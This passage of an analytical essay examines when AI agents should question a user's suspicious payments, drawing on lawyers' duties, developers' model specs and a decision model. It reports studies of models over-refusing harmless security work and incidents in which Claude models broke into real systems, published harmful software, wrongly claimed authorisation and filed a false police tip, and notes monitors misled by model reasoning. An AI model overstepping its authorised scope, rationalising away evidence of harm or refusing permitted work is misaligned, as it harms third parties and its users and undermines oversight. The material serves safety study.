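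The objections are stronger against some of the four rules than others. They have little force against the no-avoidance rule, which requires nothing of an agent until it already has strong grounds for suspicion. But they are a serious problem for the ask-everyone rule, at least until a legislature has decided which tasks are dangerous enough to require questions and who may see the answers.

### How lawyers deal with the same problem

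Lawyers are a closer comparison than banks in one respect, because they owe loyalty and confidentiality to the clients they may have to question. Participants at the law-following AI workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that lawyers and trustees owe to the people who depend on them.

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which each state may adopt or change. The rules forbid a lawyer to help with conduct she knows is criminal or fraudulent. *How To Combat Money Laundering* (Kewalramani and Kwon, 2020) describes ABA Formal Opinion 491, which explains when that prohibition requires a lawyer to ask questions. She may not ignore the obvious or deliberately avoid learning that a client is using her services for a crime. But her duty depends on what she already knows,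 and the opinion says it is "not a freestanding, blanket obligation" to scrutinise every client.

In the opinion's examples, a lawyer's duty to inquire depends on the context. One prospective client wants to bring money into the United States with as little tax as possible, but he has left it off his tax returns and won't say where he works, where the money came from or which bank holds it. The lawyer must inquire, because these facts together create a high probability of illegal activity. When a long-standing client asks the lawyer to set up a company to buy a ranch, the lawyer probably need not ask more if the deal fits the client's usual business. If a stranger makes the same request and says he has just won the money in Las Vegas, the lawyer may be wise to make some preliminary checks.

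"High probability" is also the threshold for willful blindness, so the opinion is closest to the no-avoidance rule. A 2018 New York City Bar opinion comes closer to the red-flag rule. It treats helping with a suspicious transaction as incompetent if a reasonable lawyer with serious doubts would have investigated or declined.

Three New York lawyers were disciplined after failing to question the people they were helping. One of them, Rimberg, agreed to receive about $1 million in cash at his office and wire it to several accounts for a fee of $25,000. The client said the money was "clean" and would pay for a film. Rimberg admitted that he "didn't feel good about" the transaction, but he apparently made no attempt to verify the story. The cash was drug money, and Rimberg pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. A court suspended him from practice for three years.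 The other two, Koplik and Jankoff, advised people who claimed to represent an African minister whose funds were suspicious. Jankoff said he needed to make inquiries but gave the advice without making them. Both received a public censure.

In August 2023, after years of pressure on the profession to do more about money laundering, the ABA amended Model Rule 1.16. The amended rule tells a lawyer to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation" before accepting it and as the work continues. The depth of the inquiry depends on the risk, including who the client is, what he wants and which countries are involved. A lawyer must refuse or withdraw if the client insists on using her services for a crime or fraud after she has explained that she can't help. This is a light version of the ask-everyone rule, since every client gets some scrutiny but the rancher who has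 been a client for 20 years gets very little. The amended rule binds lawyers only in states that adopt it.

An agent could copy the lawyers' approach fairly easily. It would pay some attention to the purpose of every large payment and ask only when what it already knows leaves real doubt. If the user refused to answer, the agent could decline, as a lawyer can.

The comparison with lawyers is weaker on trust and punishment. The law generally protects what a client tells a lawyer in confidence, so it is safer to explain an embarrassing payment to a lawyer than to an agent. A lawyer who ignores the obvious can lose her licence, but an agent has no licence or career, so the penalty would have to fall on its developer or the business that deployed it.

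### What developers tell their models

Developers have no statute that sets out what an agent should do about the five payments. The closest guidance is in the documents they write for their own models. The 2024 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, is reproduced in part in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* and included the defaults "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". A clarifying question, such as "Which account should I pay first?", usually helps a model do what the user wants and need not test whether she is honest.

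OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and use judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", describes how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend. Models must also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. An agent following this guidance should not ignore the message about keeping the payments small, but it has considerable discretion over whether to ask about it.

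OpenAI has a reason not to give its models a wider role as investigators. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale. It wants them to follow a chain of command instead, with OpenAI's own rules at the top. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the October version of the spec similar in substance to the previous one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. The five payments would make a better example, since reasonable people could disagree about them.

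Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Claude should refuse some very dangerous tasks even if only one requester in a million would misuse them, but it can help with others even if most requesters have bad intentions, because those tasks could do little harm. A user's stated reasons can count for or against helping, and clear ill intent can justify refusing an otherwise acceptable request. The constitution also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

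Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unnecessary stops during long tasks, but regards the moment before a destructive action as the best time to ask a human for confirmation. An irreversible transfer might count as destructive. Asking would protect a user who had mistyped an account number, but it wouldn't stop a launderer, who would confirm the transfer.

Both documents lean towards a flexible form of the red-flag rule. They are also voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them at any time, as OpenAI just did.

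OpenAI has tried to make the user's intent matter less. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues at the company, describes a training method based on the model's answer rather than on whether the user means harm. Older training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, which works badly when the same question could come from a firework technician or a bomb-maker. The new method multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its safety to set the reward. If detailed instructions scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the reward would be 0. General safety advice that scored 0.6 and 1 would receive 0.6, so the model learns to give the technician some help without telling a bomb-maker how to build a bomb. The researchers found that this made models both safer and more helpful on such questions than training them to refuse.

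The method suits information better than payments, because a partial explanation can be useful in a way that sending part of the $8,000 usually isn't. The closest equivalent for payments would be for the agent to fill in the five transfers and leave the user to approve them in her bank's app. The agent would not have to judge her intent, but if the money came from crime, the agent would still have done most of the work of moving it.

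## When a question is worth asking, and how AI agents behave

The agent with the five $8,000 payments can make them, refuse, or ask what they are for. Asking delays the user but may expose a launderer, so it can be the best or the worst of the three options.

### What a question is worth

A simple model of the choice needs six quantities. The values below are invented, and the benefit, harm and cost share an arbitrary unit.

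| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the task is wrongful | 0.05 |
| H | Harm if the agent helps with a wrongful task | 200 |
| B | Benefit if the agent helps with an honest task | 10 |
| d | Chance that a question exposes a wrongdoer | 0.5 |
| f | Chance that a question wrongly stops an honest user | 0.02 |
| c | Cost of asking | 0.5 |

Refusing is worth 0, because it brings neither the benefit nor the harm. The other two choices work out as follows.

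Helping: (1 − p)B − pH = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5

Asking: (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)H − c = 0.95 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 = 3.81

Asking is clearly best here. Nineteen in 20 users are honest, but a wrongful payment does 20 times as much harm as an honest one does good, so paying without asking is slightly worse than refusing. Asking halves the expected harm and burdens honest users very little.

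This result depends heavily on d. If the agent accepts any answer, a launderer can type "roofers" and d falls to 0. Asking is then worth −1.19, which is worse than either helping or refusing, because the agent bothers everyone without catching any wrongdoers. Asking beats refusing only if d is above about 0.12, which means catching roughly one wrongdoer in eight. On these numbers, an agent that cannot check answers should refuse.

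Whether to ask also depends on p, the chance of wrongdoing. With d at 0.5, asking is the best choice when p is between about 0.7% and 8.5%. Below that range there are too few wrongdoers to justify the inconvenience of asking, and above it too many of them get past the question. This somewhat supports the red-flag rule over the ask-everyone rule, since a red flag can move an ordinary payment into the range where asking is worthwhile. If the agent can check answers well enough to raise d to 0.9, the range widens to between 0.4% and 31%, so the agent can keep serving more honest people whose requests look odd.

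Asking a question may do some good even if the agent would accept any answer. A launderer may drop the request when asked, as bank customers sometimes do, and that effect can be included in the model as part of d. His answer may also leave a record, which is useful only if somebody keeps it and can read it. If the record allowed investigators to undo 12% of the harm, it would be worth about as much as a 12% chance of exposing him immediately.

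Another assumption of the model is that launderers give up when refused. If half of them found another agent, refusing would prevent only half the harm, so the effective H would be 100. Helping would then be the best choice when the question is worthless. Every careless provider could offer the excuse that launderers would go elsewhere, which is a reason to hold them all to the same rule.

### Unclear instructions

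Most research on when agents ask questions is about instructions that leave something out, such as "pay the roofer" when the user has hired two. The user wants the agent to understand her, so she has no reason to lie. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) accordingly values a question by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about the user's goal. That measure would work badly when the agent doubts the purpose of a payment, because the answer "to pay roofers" could remove a lot of uncertainty and still be false.

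Models generally ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, describes two earlier studies of this tendency. ClarifyMT-Bench found it across ten models and found that it got worse as conversations went on. In Noisy-ToolBench, researchers removed or garbled details that agents needed to use software tools, and the agents tended to make up the missing details.

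Telling a model to ask more does not reliably help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask more either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. The first teaches a model when to ask by rewarding or penalising it according to whether the request was ambiguous. The second teaches it how to ask by rewarding questions when the user's reply raises the probability that a second, unchanging model gives to the correct answer.

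A fair test of timing must penalise needless questions as well as failures to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes one such test, HiL-Bench. *AgentAbstain* pairs its cases with variants in which the agent should act, so an agent cannot do well by always stopping. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and lets the agent consult a stand-in user who has the full instructions. It records how often the agent asks and how much each question improves the result. It also varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be, which is c in the decision model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports that models differed widely in when and how they asked across LHAW's 285 incomplete tasks.

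### Doubtful purposes

The instruction to send $40,000 to five accounts is clear. An agent that always understands what its user wants could still launder money for her, so handling unclear instructions well doesn't show that it would question a doubtful purpose.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on computer security, where the same work can help a defender or an attacker. For each of 430 software flaws, they asked every model, in separate sessions, to explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. Three security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker. The researchers counted 157 demonstrations as low-risk. They thought a model should provide these and all the explanations, but refuse the other demonstrations and all the working attacks.

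No model managed this. Five of the seven closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, refused every demonstration, however harmless. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused almost none. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk demonstrations (93%) than the high-risk ones (76%).

The researchers scored each model by adding the share of safe requests it helped with to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting 1, so a model that always refuses or always helps scores 0. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. A crude rule of explaining every flaw and refusing everything else would have scored 0.733. Similarly, a company's apparent risk made little difference to the replies that Findley, Nielson and Sharman got from the banks they emailed. Judging the risk of requests to the models is difficult, though. Any two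 of the experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky only 82% of the time.

Saebo and colleagues then tested whether a stated purpose mattered. They gave five models 50 of the tasks, preceded by one of four explanations: the user had a lab assignment, worked on a company's security team, was testing a client's defences, or was measuring the abilities of AI models. Three of the models barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation, but only 20.8% when the user mentioned a lab assignment. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without the lab explanation, but its help with safe requests fell from 53.4% to 37.0% when the explanation was included.

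Anyone can claim to have a lab assignment, yet GPT-5.6 Terra let dangerous requests through more often when users gave that explanation. With Opus 5.5, honest students fared worse when they gave it than when they said nothing. These are the two ways a question can fail in the decision model, by letting wrongdoers pass and by stopping honest users.

A stated purpose may have changed how a provider's filter classified the words, rather than how the model responded to the explanation. In the main test, 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the provider, whose filters blocked the request or passed it to another model. The scoring also gave a model no credit for asking to see the assignment or the client's contract, which is what a bank would do.

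When a user's purpose is doubtful, a model can offer help with a safer task instead of asking about the purpose or refusing. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compares how models respond to innocent, ambiguous and malicious requests for the same capability. It found that models were safer when they responded to ambiguous requests this way than when they gave vaguer information about the original task. For example, if a user asks how to move $40,000 without attracting attention, a model could explain how to tell her bank about the payments in advance.

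### Agents that explained away the evidence

An agent also collects its own evidence during a long task, and it may interpret that evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The instructions also did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

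In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a real public site. The researchers later showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It usually described what it found as part of an elaborate simulation.

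The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the target was real, shown just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. When it wrote that there was some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the statement 56% of the time and stopped or cut back only 7% of the time. An explicit statement that the site was on the public internet did stop it from publishing there.

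Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission.

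The better question made Opus 4.7 look for a specific grant of permission, and there wasn't one. It did this without giving the model any new facts. A bank investigator gets a similar advantage by asking a customer where the money came from instead of whether it is legitimate.

Timing also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to attack only the named systems was the last thing it read, but in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Its willingness to acknowledge real-world effects peaked shortly after it chose its plan and had fallen almost to zero by the time it published the software. An agent that waits until the final step to ask questions may by then see nothing to ask about.

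An agent also needs permission to stop. After its target shut down, an unreleased research model attacked neighbouring machines on the network. The researchers replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, and it always stopped within four steps of losing its target. When they replayed it from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten steps only 40% of the time. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task eight times, but the command to quit didn't work.

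The configuration error does not fully explain this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Agents can also overstep in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that worked around restrictions on data or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing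 someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal and the cases themselves much less severe than the break-ins. But a false tip helps nobody, so even a small chance that the form was real made it worth checking before submitting it.

In simulations based on the break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. Anthropic is cautious about these figures. The newer models did serious harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.

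### How close this comes to willful blindness

Mythos 5's run contains hints of both parts of the *Global-Tech* test, which are believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding learning it. Its copies could recognise the evidence, and the model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers described their question as a private note that operators would not read (27%, against 13% otherwise). It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Several times it set the question aside, reasoning that its next step would work either way, though not when it was about to cause harm.

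But the evidence that the model believed its surroundings were real is weak. The copies saw each item without the history that had led the original model to expect a simulation. The researchers once asked the model how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%, then lowered that to 1 or 2% when they challenged it. If those answers were sincere, the model's estimate was far below the legal threshold. Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal state and found only weak evidence that it was less certain than it wrote. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading.

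Anthropic calls the two failings biased reasoning and recklessness. If a model can have a legal state of mind, reckless disregard seems the closest fit for Mythos 5, which proceeded despite a serious and obvious risk. Opus 4.7 is more like the teller who had reason to be suspicious but wasn't, because it recognized that the company was real and almost never considered whether it had permission.

The research model is harder to classify because it did inquire. It asked a good question, whether the internet was real, and spent a long time testing it before concluding that it was inside a replica. But it judged its own answer leniently. It read 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy read 66% of them that way.

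A rule against avoiding confirmation would probably not have stopped any of these models, because each had an explanation that it appeared to accept. The Model Penal Code's exception for honest belief covers even a person who has talked himself into the belief. A red-flag rule could have worked better if it had required the agent to get a person's approval before touching any system that its instructions did not name, even when it found its own explanation convincing.

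### When no agent sees the whole task

Suppose the user opens five separate sessions and asks for one $8,000 payment in each. If the agent keeps no memory between sessions, it sees only a single transfer to a new account each time, and might reasonably put the chance of wrongdoing at 1% instead of 5%. A fifth of the money is at stake in each session, so B is 2 and H is 40.

Helping: 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 40 = 1.58

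Asking: 0.99 × 0.98 × 2 − 0.01 × 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 = 1.24

An agent that saw all five payments should ask about them. The agent in each session sees only one, so it should make that payment without asking, and nobody has deliberately avoided learning about the others.

This can happen without the user planning it. A business may have one agent read email, another prepare invoices and a third send money, just to get the work done faster. Only the agent that reads email then sees the message about keeping the payments small. Adding up what the agents knew, as Bownes did with the Bank of New England's employees, would not create a suspicion that none of them had.

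Saebo and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a split can help an attacker. In a separate experiment, they asked models to build working attacks and sometimes supplied a finished demonstration of the flaw. For the most dangerous class of demonstrations, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without one and 26 of 27 with one. A model that provides such a demonstration in one session may therefore complete much of an attack that it would have refused to carry out.

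A model can also repeat the same mistake in separate sessions. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model mistook the same real company for the fictional target in four runs of one exercise. In the run the researchers studied most closely, it came across user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind.

A shared record could list what users asked for and why, what the agents did, and which questions were still unanswered. An agent handling the fifth payment would see the other four and could again put the chance of wrongdoing at 5%. If an agent refused a launderer in one session, he could not start over by rewording his request in another. If one run of the Opus 4.7 exercise had recorded that the company was real and had not given permission, later runs might have left it alone.

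The record could also spread an error. If the first run had written that the company was part of the exercise, the others might have taken this as confirmation, much as the review and the investigation at Barclays reinforced each other. Anthropic found that a bad explanation can mislead the software that checks an agent's work. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when the reasoning was removed. NatWest's investigators similarly accepted the relationship manager's story about Fowler Oldfield.

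Leaving out explanations altogether would not work either, because the same monitor caught the research model's attack mainly from what the model wrote about the harm it had done. A record should therefore keep events separate from the agent's conclusions, so that a reviewer can look at the events before reading the explanation.

Even a good record covers only the agents that share it, and a broader record also reveals more about honest users. A launderer could give each of five payments to a different company's agent, and none of those companies would see the others' records. But the bank would still see the payments together if they all came from one account.
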